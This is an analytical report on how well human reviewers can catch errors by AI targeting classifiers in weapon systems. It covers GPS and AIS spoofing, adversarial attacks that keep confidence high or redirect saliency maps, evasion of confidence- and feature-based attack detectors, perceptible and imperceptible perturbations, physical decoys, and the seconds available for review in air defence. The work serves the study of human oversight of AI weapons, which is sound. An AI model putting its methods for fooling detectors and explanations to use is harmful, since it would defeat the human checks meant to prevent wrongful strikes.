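A satellite-navigation receiver measures when signals from several satellites arrive and calculates its position from the differences. It normally passes on only coordinates and a time. Ships broadcast their coordinates, name, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to avoid collisions. Friendly military units report their coordinates over their own networks. In both cases, the reviewer sees a marker on a map.

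A ship's marker on the map gives a reviewer almost nothing to inspect. The crew can enter a false name, another transmitter can broadcast a ship that isn't there, and a spoofed receiver can report a wrong position without the crew intending it. The signal's strength and direction might reveal the deception, but the map doesn't show them. A reviewer can catch a ship that crosses land or jumps 100 kilometres between reports, but would miss a false position that changes smoothly and at a reasonable speed.

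A false position is most dangerous for weapon review when it belongs to a friendly unit. Suppose the enemy has shifted a friendly unit's reported position by two kilometres. A reviewer who checks a proposed target against the map of friendly forces and finds nobody nearby will then be more confident in a wrong target. Encrypted military navigation signals make such shifts harder, but a unit whose signal is jammed may send no position at all, so friendly troops may be present where the map shows none.

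### What can expose a false target

People can make some use of this kind of data. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) describes an experiment in which ten operators looked for a missile launcher in 1,560 simulated radar images, some of which included up to four cargo trucks as possible distractions. The trucks slowed the operators in some cases, but did not make them miss more launchers or report more false ones. The researchers suggest that the trucks' radar returns may have been too different from the launcher's to cause confusion. An enemy would try to choose a false target with more similar returns. Operators did worse in heavy clutter and when the launcher was facing directly towards or away from the radar, and an enemy may be able to choose those conditions too.

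Training can make reviewers more likely to catch errors. O'Kane and O'Connor (1998), in *Strategy for combat vehicle thermal recognition training*, tested software on 109 soldiers and found that it effectively taught them the shapes and positions of a vehicle's heat sources. Some newer evidence covers deliberate fakes, but in ordinary pictures. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts separated real images from AI-generated ones with 72% accuracy before a 30-minute course and about 82% after it. Accuracy on the real images rose by 14 percentage points, so the analysts rejected fewer genuine pictures. For radar or infrared, a course would need realistic examples of both deceptions and normal targets, seen from many angles and in different conditions.

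A second person may also help. The U.S. Army's *Disagreements help team perception, study finds* describes 39 two-person teams that identified armoured vehicles in simulated daylight, infrared and night-vision views. Teams with more frequent disagreements performed better, even when the disagreements themselves did not produce more correct answers. The vehicles were hard to identify, but nobody had disguised them. Both people also need to form their own view, which is difficult if the machine's label is already on the screen.

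A specialist with access to the raw returns behind a symbol could see that a tracker had joined the echoes of two aircraft, or that a false signal was too strong or too regular to come from a real object. The system has to record those returns, which some sensors may not do, and send them to someone who knows what normal ones look like. Even then, a good enough imitation of an echo will look right in the raw data.

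A different kind of sensor can avoid that problem if it observes the same object at the same time and its data reaches the reviewer before the decision. The reviewer also has to know where each report came from. A command post may receive the same false track from a radar, a neighbouring unit and a headquarters. If the last two are only relaying the radar's data, the three reports are one piece of evidence.

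## Confidence scores and saliency maps on adversarial inputs

Many classifiers can show the reviewer a confidence score or a saliency map along with the label. The confidence score is a number that people often read as the probability that the label is right. The saliency map is an overlay marking the parts of the image that supposedly led the classifier to choose that label. Either could help a reviewer decide which identifications to doubt. But the classifier computes both from the same image it used to choose the label, so an enemy who has tampered with the image may have changed the score and the map too.

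### How a classifier produces a confidence score

A neural network first calculates a raw score for every class it knows. It then usually converts these into shares of 100% with the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, and the sum runs over all the classes. The classifier picks the class with the largest share and reports that share as its confidence. Suppose it knows only two classes, missile launcher and truck, and gives an image raw scores of 9 and 4. Then

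$$p_{\text{launcher}} = \frac{e^{9}}{e^{9}+e^{4}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5}} \approx 0.993$$

and the display reads "launcher, 99.3%".

Raw scores of 2 and −3 would give the same 99.3%, because only the difference between them matters. The formula always divides the full 100% among the known classes. If the image shows a hay wagon or an inflatable decoy, the classifier still splits the 100% between launcher and truck, and a few launcher-like features may be enough to give "launcher" a high figure. The 99.3% means only that "launcher" fits much better than "truck", and the object may be neither. Engineers can add a class for "neither", but it will work best on the kinds of object they included in training.

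### What calibration measures

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the classifier's answer, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of their time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. They sorted each network's answers into bins by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. This calibration error was 16.53% for a 110-layer network that classified small photographs into 100 categories.

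A correction called temperature scaling cut it to 1.26%. It divides every raw score by a single number, which engineers choose using data held back from training. Dividing the raw scores by 2 lowers the launcher's confidence from 99.3% to 92.4%. The label doesn't change, and in a two-class system neither does the ranking of images by confidence. A decoy that had a higher confidence score than a real launcher before the correction still has one afterwards.

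Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to set the correction come from the same distribution as the data the classifier later processes. An enemy who chooses the inputs breaks that assumption. In the earlier example, 950 of 1,000 nominations are correct, so a classifier that gives each one a score of 95% is perfectly calibrated. If the enemy then adds 100 false targets that also score 95%, only 86% of the nominations are correct, but the reviewer still sees 95% on all 1,100.

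### Attacks that leave confidence high

Once an attacker has made the wrong class score highest, raising its raw score further also raises the network's confidence, so low confidence may fail to reveal an attack. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) set a detector to flag images with unusually low confidence, at a threshold that would also flag 5% of ordinary images. It flagged none of the images altered by a standard attack, and none of a second set that Borji had altered until people could hardly recognize them while the network kept its original answer.

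A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of ordinary images did much better. It flagged 98% of the standard attacks and all of the unrecognizable images. But when Borji changed the attack to also keep those features close to normal, the detector flagged none of the unrecognizable images, and the attack remained almost as effective. Detection also fell to zero for a detector fitted to different data, so an attacker may not need a copy of the detector in service.

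Some attacks make a wrong answer look more certain than the original answer. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) studied CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text descriptions. The paper measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when the percentages are spread evenly across classes and low when one class has nearly all of them. For two classes, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, while the launcher's 99.3% gives an entropy of about 0.06 bits. On most of the 16 datasets, attacks lowered both CLIP's accuracy and its entropy.

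*AEGIS* (2026) describes a design that responds better, a classifier that estimates how much evidence supports each class. Its entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, rose on adversarial inputs. That would help a reviewer against an attacker who ignores the uncertainty estimate, but an attacker can also target the estimate itself. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that attacks on entropy exploited poor calibration in a model that training had made nominally robust to standard attacks. An enemy could use such an attack to make the classifier appear certain that a decoy is a real target, or so doubtful about a real launcher that the reviewer vetoes the strike.

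Mathematical guarantees for confidence under attack are very recent. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on how badly calibrated a classifier can become when an attacker changes an image by no more than a set amount. They tested the method on 11 medical imaging tasks, and note that earlier guarantees covered the predicted class but not calibration. The limit applies to small changes in pixel values, and an enemy who parks a decoy in a field or bolts reflectors to a truck can change the image by far more.

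All of these attacks were deliberate, but researchers carried them out on image collections, and none involved a weapon or its reviewer.

### How a saliency map works

The simplest saliency map shows how much the winning class's raw score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, write the importance of pixel $j$ as

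$$I_j = \frac{\left|\partial S / \partial x_j\right|}{\sum_i \left|\partial S / \partial x_i\right|}$$

where $S$ is the raw score of the predicted class and $x_j$ is the pixel's value. In an image of three pixels with slopes of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, the map would give them 60%, 30% and 10% of the importance. Software then draws the most important pixels in bright colours over the picture.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image the classifier's output is sensitive to, not whether the label is correct. If a classifier mistakes a truck for a launcher because of the truck's cab and wheels, the map will highlight the truck, and a reviewer could conclude that the classifier used the right part of the image.

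Saliency maps can also change abruptly between nearly identical images. If a classifier's raw score is the larger of two pixel values, pixels of 0.51 and 0.50 give a score of 0.51, and the map assigns all the importance to the first pixel. Swapping the two values leaves the score at 0.51 but moves all the importance to the second pixel. Many real networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined at kinks, like the one in this example where the two pixels are equal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the map stays constant within a piece, so a small step across a kink can change the map sharply while barely changing the prediction.

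### Changing the map without changing the answer

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou exploited this weakness using 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They made changes too small for people to notice, which greatly altered the saliency maps without changing the label or significantly changing the confidence. In one case, the network still recognized a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it. Even after random changes of the same size, the 1,000 most important pixels overlapped with the original 1,000 by less than 30% on average. The researchers point out that the maps correctly showed the network's sensitivity each time, and that the network itself was unstable.

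An attacker can also choose what a saliency map will show. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) adjusted each image to bring its map closer to a target map while keeping the network's output nearly unchanged. After a few thousand small adjustments, a picture of a dog had the map of a picture of a cat. They did this with six kinds of map, on 100 images for each. No label changed, and the output typically changed by around 0.001. In a demonstration, they made a map spell out that the explanation had been manipulated.

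In these experiments the network's answer stayed right, but an enemy deceiving a weapon needs a wrong answer with a plausible map. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also lists attacks of that sort, in which the prediction changes and the explanation stays similar. McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications*, which had US Air Force Research Laboratory funding, that the map of an ordinary adversarial image can show an analyst the false class that the attacker was aiming for, but a manipulated map can hide it. They write that people generally can't detect adversarial images and so rely on explanation maps. This fits with Danks's turtle, because someone can see that the object is a turtle without noticing that anyone has altered the pixels. The map matters most when the analyst can't identify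 the object by eye.

*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) tested whether saliency maps would expose false bright spots added to radar images to fool a classifier. Maps that highlighted 50 pixels covered between 54.9% and 90.7% of the added spots, depending on the attack and the classifier, while maps that highlighted 10 pixels covered between 23.5% and 73.6%. Such maps could help an analyst, who would still have to tell the false spots from genuine parts of the vehicle that the maps also highlight.

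### Attempts to make maps robust

Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing the network's kinks before computing the map could restore the original map. They acknowledged that an attacker who knew about the smoothing could attack the smoothed map too, though with more difficulty.

Adversarial training also changes the maps, concentrating them on fewer pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes the maps from adversarial training as sharper but sometimes brittle, and adds smoothing inside the network to make them more stable. People in its user study found the resulting maps more sufficient and trustworthy. This could be a disadvantage for a weapon's reviewer, because a more convincing map also makes a wrong label more convincing.

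Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer guarantees for individual pixels. Their method adds random noise to an image many times and computes a map for each noisy copy. It certifies a pixel as important only if the pixel ranks near the top in a large enough share of the copies, and leaves it uncertified if the ranking fluctuates. They applied the method to 12 kinds of map and five networks. The guarantee covers any change to the image smaller than

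$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise, τ is the required share of copies, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same bell-curve conversion as Z in the formula for sensitivity. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixels.

In an invented example where pixels run from 0 to 1, the noise is 0.1 and the required share is 90%, the guarantee covers changes up to a size of about 0.13. Turning 100 pixels of a greyscale image from black to white is a change of size 10, nearly 80 times as large. This kind of certification protects against subtle tampering with the image file, but not against most objects an enemy might place in the scene.

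New attacks continue to appear. *eXIAA* (2025) proposes one that needs no access to the model's internals. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), Babadi and Karimipour redirected CLIP's heatmaps while changing its probabilities by at most 0.004. On one large photograph collection, the most highlighted regions before and after the attack overlapped by only 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 would mean no change. On another collection the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87, so the attack was less effective there.

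### Whether scores and maps help people reject wrong answers

Even a saliency map or confidence score that the enemy has not manipulated is useful only if it changes what the reviewer does. The user studies on this question concern ordinary errors, and nobody in them manipulated the map or score.

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, report one of the more encouraging results for saliency maps. They used unaltered photographs that a classifier mislabels with high confidence but people recognise easily, such as an accordion that it labelled a breastplate. The 160 participants, 40 in each of four groups, had to predict which of two labels the classifier had chosen. Without help, people mostly assumed that the classifier had chosen the label they would have chosen. The published coefficients imply that a typical participant predicted about 26%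 of the classifier's errors without maps and about 49% with them. Where the classifier was right, the maps reduced correct predictions slightly, from about 97% to 95%.

This is a large improvement, but 49% is still no better than guessing between the two labels. The task also differs from review, where the reviewer sees the label and has to decide whether to believe it. If the photograph clearly shows an accordion, a reviewer can reject the label "breastplate" without a saliency map.

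In *Engaging with AI*, a 2025 study of AI-assisted decisions, people saw an AI's suggestions first alone and then with an added aid. Visual explanations did not significantly improve how well people distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. Displayed confidence levels did, although people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same pattern. In one of its three studies, seeing the AI's prediction made people more accurate, and adding an explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. In a comparison of formats, people recovered from wrong advice most often when they saw probabilities and least often when they saw explanations written by a language model, but the differences were not statistically significant. People who saw those explanations also often agreed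 with the AI when it was right, so the explanations may simply have made them more willing to agree.

Showing alternatives can have a similar effect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. When people saw the AI's two leading answers, they did much better on the 46 questions it had got right but did not improve meaningfully on the 76 it had got wrong. An aid like this raises average accuracy but may not increase the share of AI errors that people catch.

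The content of an explanation also seems to matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which explaining why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance, compared with the usual explanations that support its answer. A weapon's display could list an object's features that don't fit the label "launcher", but if the classifier that assigned the label also selects those features, an attack on it may keep them off the list.

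Little is known about whether any of this holds under attack. McCoppin and colleagues cite a report that user trust after attacks is poorly studied. They also list as open questions how analysts compare with software at detecting altered images and whether more robust explanations would improve the analysts' performance.

### Where these cues remain useful

A calibrated score is useful against ordinary errors. Blur, distance or an awkward angle often brings the raw scores closer together, which lowers the confidence and gives the reviewer a reason to check. The AI in the complementarity study was wrong on 62% of its low-confidence questions, so those were good ones to send to people. Saliency maps can expose a different kind of fault. If they keep highlighting the road instead of the vehicle, engineers may discover that the classifier has learned to recognize the places where launchers usually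 park.

When the system is under attack, a low confidence score or a saliency map centred on the background is still a reason to look again, though the enemy may have caused it so that the reviewer vetoes a real target. A high score with a map centred on the vehicle should reassure the reviewer much less than in peacetime, because an attacker may be able to produce both.

The danger is greatest when scores decide which targets get a careful look. Suppose 40 of the 50 ordinary errors in the earlier example are among the 200 nominations with the lowest scores. By carefully checking only those 200, reviewers examine 80% of the errors with a fifth of the work. If the enemy's 100 false targets all score highly, reviewers following the same rule check none of them carefully, and the share of errors they examine falls to 27%.

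## Inputs that deceive the classifier, the reviewer or both

A reviewer who can't rely on the classifier's scores and overlays can still look at the picture itself. How much that helps depends on whether the enemy's deception fools the classifier, the reviewer or both.

| Whom it fools | Example | What the reviewer can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The machine, in a way people can see | A printed patch on a vehicle | Can reject a label that is plainly wrong |
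| The machine, in a way people cannot see | Slight changes to an image's pixel values | Can reject the label if the object is easy to recognize |
| The person | Camouflage that doesn't affect the classifier | Nothing, and may veto a correct identification |
| Both | A realistic decoy | Can stop the error only with independent evidence |

Reviewers can stop an error without noticing the tampering if they see that the label is wrong. A reviewer can reject the label "rifle" for a turtle even if the shell looks normal. But if the classifier mistakes one armoured vehicle for another and the reviewer can't tell the two apart in that image, the reviewer can catch the error only by noticing the tampering. Invisible changes are therefore most dangerous for targets that people already find hard to identify.

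The table covers only objects that the machine shows to the reviewer, not targets that a deception makes it overlook.

### Small changes that affect human vision

Danks is mostly right that people are robust to these attacks in photographs, but they aren't completely immune. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people with pictures of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They added a perturbation, a calculated pattern of pixel changes, to each picture so that a classifier would mistake it for the other member of its pair. They designed the perturbations to fool ten neural networks at once, and blurred the networks' input roughly as the human eye does.

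Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and the viewer chose between two answers. With cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on clean ones. The same was true of 19 of 24 people with spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 with the vegetables.

Any noise might make a picture harder to recognize, so the researchers also tested each perturbation upside down. This kept the amount of noise the same, but the perturbation no longer lined up with the picture. Depending on the group, between 63% and 72% of people did worse with the perturbation the right way up than upside down, compared with about half expected by chance. These percentages don't measure how much worse they did.

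In another part of the experiment, neither available answer was correct. For example, people had to label an image of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog" after the researchers had perturbed it towards "dog". They chose the intended animal significantly more than half the time. The bias was significant in their quick answers but not in their slowest ones.

The effect on machines was much stronger. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks that the researchers had not used to design them. People with unlimited time generally still saw the right object, even though the changes were large enough to notice. Elsayed and colleagues had kept the viewing time very short so that people would make some mistakes even on clean pictures, which made a small effect detectable. The radar analysts in the experiment by Setter's team spent about four seconds on each vehicle, roughly sixty times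 as long. Elsayed's result is therefore a reason to worry about reviewers who only glance at an image, but it is weak evidence about reviewers who have time to look properly.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, looked for smaller shifts. They showed people two pictures, neither of which contained, for example, a cat, and asked which looked more like one. People chose the picture perturbed towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance. This doesn't show that an attacker can make a reviewer misidentify a tank, because people can favour one picture in a forced choice without believing that it shows a cat.

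Veerabadran and colleagues also say that someone who sees a perturbation might dismiss it as a harmless imaging artefact. This matters for review because military images are often grainy or distorted even when no one has tampered with them.

### Guessing what the machine saw

Danks's argument relies on machine errors looking absurd to people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) questioned how absurd these errors look. In eight experiments, they showed 1,800 online participants images that had fooled classifiers and, in most of the experiments, asked them to guess the machine's answer.

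The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. People chose between the network's label and one taken at random from the other images. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, people chose from all 48 labels to say what each pattern looked like, and 90% of them agreed with the network more often than chance.

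Some of the images were closer to what a reviewer might see. People as a group preferred the machine's wrong label to a random one for all 22 photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and for 78% of 106 computer-generated objects with misleading surface textures. But doing better than chance doesn't mean that people usually guessed the machine's label.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) disputes the finding. It reports that agreement between people and networks was weak and highly variable. It attributes the agreement that remained to people making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, which the short list of possible answers made easier. When its experiments controlled for the choice of images, answers and attack, agreement fell almost to chance.

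Even if the original result holds, the images may not have fooled anyone. Zhou and Firestone compare the result to seeing a dog in a cloud without thinking the cloud is a dog. They had told most participants that the machine sometimes gave surprising answers, so people were looking for a resemblance. Seeing such resemblances could help a reviewer work out why the software had called an oddly painted truck a launcher.

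Showing reviewers the classifier's label could make a wrong label easier to believe. Zhou and Firestone note that labels help people identify objects, especially in ambiguous or degraded images. A reviewer who sees "launcher" beside a blurred thermal picture may find launcher-like features in it. They also conjecture that an attack will tend to look to people like the object it is meant to be mistaken for if its noise is visible, it works across different systems, and the machine it fools recognizes objects as well as a person does. If so, the attacks most likely to work in the physical world would also look least absurd to a reviewer. Zhou and Firestone doubt that this applies to tiny changes spread across a whole image.

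### Noticing that someone has altered an image

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice such changes. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of birds in five versions. One version was clean, and the other four altered each pixel by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. For each of the 50 images, people had to say whether someone had altered it.

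Participants in the study almost always missed the weakest perturbations, which altered a photograph by a single step. They noticed more than half of those at 4 steps and more than 80% of those at 8. But a single step was enough to defeat an ordinary classifier. One network correctly identified 74% of the clean photographs and only 0.15% of those altered by one step.

Adversarial training can help a reviewer even when it fails against strong attacks, because it forces the enemy to make changes that people can see. A network of the same design, trained on altered pictures, was 28% accurate against the weakest perturbation, compared with 35% on clean photographs. Its accuracy fell below 5% only at 8 steps, where people usually notice the change. However, the training roughly halved the network's accuracy on clean pictures. The researchers' own training method recovered much of that loss, reaching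 57% on clean photographs and 44% at one step, but its accuracy at 8 steps fell below 2%.

Reviewers of real targets would probably notice less than the participants, who knew they were looking for perturbations, had just seen examples, and faced a set in which four out of five pictures were altered. A reviewer has no such warning, and the research on rare targets suggests that people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. The test also didn't ask people to check the classifier's label. The classifier chose among 200 species of bird, and most people couldn't tell from a clear picture of a sparrow whether the classifier had confused it with another kind of sparrow. Telling similar military vehicles apart could be just as hard for a reviewer without the right training.

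### Images that the machine reads and people cannot

An attacker can also alter an image so that the machine still classifies it correctly but a person can't recognize it. Borji's altered images got past confidence-based detectors, and he claims a large gap between people and machines in recognizing such images. Most of his evidence, however, comes from tests of other software in place of people. For example, a second network recognized 48.5% of the most heavily altered images, while the network under study recognized all of them.

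The only human evidence is a pilot with five people and 260 judgements. They identified 85% of the clean pictures, which were only 32 pixels wide, and about 8% of the most altered ones, for which they usually chose "cannot tell". The 8% figure is based on 12 judgements and has a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 25%. The drop is too large to be explained by the small sample, so it is safe to conclude that the most altered pictures are hard for people to identify.

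It is less clear whether the changes affect people any differently from random noise. Noise of the same overall strength made the pictures about as hard for the five people to recognize, and the pilot was too small to separate the two. With larger photographs, a different network gave the original answer for only about 10% of the images, so an attacker would need to know which model the weapon uses.

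This kind of deception would make the reviewer the weak point in a weapon system. The classifier would correctly report a launcher, but a careful reviewer would see only coloured noise and veto the strike. An enemy could get the same result without a neural network, because smoke, netting or bad weather can also leave a person unsure. A reviewer who instead approved whatever the classifier reported about unreadable images would approve strikes on these real targets, but also on any false ones.

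### How well attacks work in the field

Most of these experiments put altered images straight into a computer. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organization RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked whether an enemy could do the same with real objects and sensors. They imagined US forces using software to search camera, radar and intercepted radio data for a valuable enemy asset, with people reviewing only the detections.

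For the field test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property, with printed patches on the Jeep or on the ground beside its route, and filmed it from a drone. They designed the patches with complete knowledge of the three detection models, which is the best case for an attacker. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. In the field, the patches could confuse the software when the drone was low but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The RAND team estimates that at the distances from which military aircraft watch, a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field.

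They add that even if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, the software would still identify a vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that failures in different frames are independent, which seems optimistic when the same patch appears in all of them. The vehicle could go unidentified for much longer and then be identified several times in a row.

Keeping the classifier secret gave it little protection. In a separate digital test, the RAND team attacked a classifier that was right 73% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. The team warns that both the model and the images were very simple, so these figures may not apply to a military system.

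The study also tested sound, where a person may have a large advantage over the machine. The team recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and altered the recording so that software transcribed it as "continue forward", though it still sounded the same. An analyst would have to listen to the recording, rather than read the transcript, to get the true message. The attack failed when the team sent the altered recording over a radio link.

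Cruder methods reduced accuracy more. Software that identified Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time on clean recordings, 70% after the sophisticated attack, 56% with added static and 32% at a lower sampling rate. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate reduced accuracy significantly, and people couldn't hear the difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the sophisticated attack was built for transcription software. Still, it shows that a deception people can't perceive need not be difficult to carry out.

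Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. That conclusion is well supported for patches seen from the air, but it has little bearing on the errors that most concern human review, since the study leaves out false detections and decoys. It also leaves out network attacks, in which an enemy could change the data after the sensor records it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees that many academic attacks may fail in real conditions, but argues that cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical for an enemy with access. Such an enemy could use the tiny perturbations that people almost never notice, and might also be able to change the picture on the reviewer's screen.

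According to the RAND study, some radio transmitters can put false information into a radar image that deceives both people and software, so an enemy who has one gains nothing by using only noise that fools the software alone. The point applies beyond radar. If it is right, a capable enemy has least reason to use the deceptions that reviewers are best at catching.

### Physical decoys

An enemy can fool a human reviewer with a dummy launcher that looks like a real one, and armies were building convincing dummies long before classifiers existed. Danks wrote in IEEE Spectrum that no ordinary deception would make an intelligence officer see a turtle as a rifle, but an enemy doesn't need to cause such a strange mistake.

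During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks and guns and a dummy bridge. NATO's official assessment that September credited its aircraft with hits on 93 tanks. Newsweek reported the following May that a US Air Force team had found only 14 destroyed tanks on the ground. NATO stood by its figure. The difference between the two numbers shows how hard it can be to find out afterwards what a strike destroyed, but it isn't a count of decoys hit, since Yugoslav forces may have towed some wrecks away.

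The evidence from Ukraine relies more on claims by the warring sides. In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden decoys of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Ukraine had an interest in making Russian targeting look poor, and Russia had an interest in reporting every hit as a real launcher.

These deceptions are better evidence about reviewers than about classifiers because, as far as is publicly known, people were identifying the targets. Pilots and analysts sometimes mistook dummies for real equipment. A classifier trained on pictures of real launchers may well make the same mistake, since it judges them almost entirely by appearance. A reviewer might still notice that a launcher never moves, or learn from another source that it gives off no heat or radio signals.

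Decoys can do harm even when the reviewer recognizes them. Zhang and colleagues note that large numbers of false detections would take up reviewers' time until the military had to ignore the software. They add that the military can use each decoy it identifies to train the next version of the classifier.

### The record from combat

The best-known example of wartime objects confusing image-recognition software is the car tyres seen on the wings of parked Russian bombers in satellite pictures from 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognizing an aircraft with tyres on its wings. A person looking at the same picture can still see the aircraft, but if the software misses it, the reviewer may never see the picture.

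Moore was describing how the models perform, not a strike that went wrong. There is no well-known public case of an adversarial input causing a classifier in combat to send a weapon at the wrong target. The lack of one is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the side that fired might blame the error on bad intelligence or never discover it, and the side that built the deception would want to keep it secret so it could reuse it.

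## How many seconds the reviewer has

An analyst can usually take another minute over a doubtful satellite picture, but an air-defence crew may have less than a minute in total, because an incoming missile will hit if nobody fires in time.

### Working out the time for judgement

The crew's deadline is the last moment when an interceptor can leave the launcher and still hit the threat at a safe distance. To find the time for judgement, start with how long the threat takes to fly from where the radar first detects it to the last useful intercept point. Then subtract the interceptor's flight time to that point and the time the system needs to form a track:

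$$t_{\text{review}} = \frac{D - d}{v} - \frac{d}{u} - t_{\text{track}}$$

Here $D$ is the distance at first detection, $d$ is the distance of the last useful intercept point, $v$ is the threat's speed and $u$ is the interceptor's.

Take a ship under attack from a missile that skims the waves. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the ship can't detect the missile until it comes over the horizon. That happens at a distance, in kilometres, of about

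$$D \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_{\text{antenna}}} + \sqrt{h_{\text{missile}}}\right)$$

with both heights in metres. An antenna 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres give 27.6 km. Suppose the ship has to hit the missile at least 5 km away, its interceptor averages 900 m/s, and the radar takes 10 seconds to form a track.

A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes 75 seconds to get from the horizon to the 5 km point. The interceptor's flight takes 5.6 of those seconds and tracking takes another 10, which leaves about 60 for review. A 900 m/s missile covers the same distance in 25 seconds, which leaves about 10 for review.

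These times shrink quickly if the missile is detected late. Jamming or rough seas can hide it after it crosses the horizon, while an aircraft with its own radar can report it much earlier.

| Distance at first detection | Time for review, 300 m/s missile | Time for review, 900 m/s missile |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km (reported by an aircraft) | 301 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 27.6 km (the ship's radar horizon) | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |
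| 20 km | 34 seconds | 1 second |
| 15 km | 18 seconds | None: too late to intercept at 5 km |

These figures overstate the reviewer's time. Real interceptors take time to reach full speed, and the crew may want to leave enough time for a second shot if the first one misses. If they need 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor has worked, the reviewer's 60 seconds fall to about 46. Against the faster missile, they have no time for a second shot.

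A reviewer on the loop can have even less time. If the system fires at the 300 m/s missile as soon as it has a track, the interceptor meets the missile about 20 seconds later, about 18 km from the ship. The reviewer then has 20 seconds to abort the shot, whereas a reviewer in the loop would have had 60 seconds to approve it. Firing early protects the ship better, but it leaves less time to find out whether the target is an airliner.

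A crew that doesn't know a track is false has to meet the same deadline as for a real one. An enemy who creates a false track chooses its apparent speed and distance, and therefore how long the crew has to check it. Accidental errors can also shorten the time for review. A crew that mistakes a slow aircraft for a fast missile believes it has only seconds to act, which leaves only seconds to notice the mistake.

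### What the reviewer has to do in that time

To stop a wrong engagement, a reviewer has to notice that something doesn't fit, query the target or the sensor, consult someone who may know more, decide, and act. Suppose these steps take 5, 10, 20, 5 and 5 seconds. The total is 45 seconds, which is less than the 60 available if a 300 m/s missile is detected at the horizon, but more than the 34 available if it is detected at 20 km. A reviewer who skips the consultation needs 25 seconds, which is still too long if the missile is detected at 15 km. Consulting takes longest in this example, so a hurried crew will be tempted to skip it, even though another person is often the best source of independent evidence.

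Those step times are invented, and real measurements are hard to find, but accident records give a few rough times. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes a mistaken launch from a US Navy ship. At two minutes past midnight, the tactical action officer asked how soon the missile system would be ready and was told 45 seconds. He gave the order a minute later, and at about four minutes past, an operator was pressing the buttons to fire. A crew member had asked earlier whether the situation was real. Another operator said that it was "real world", and the exchange ended without a check with the officers in charge. The two minutes therefore cover readying and firing the weapon, with no consultation about the target.

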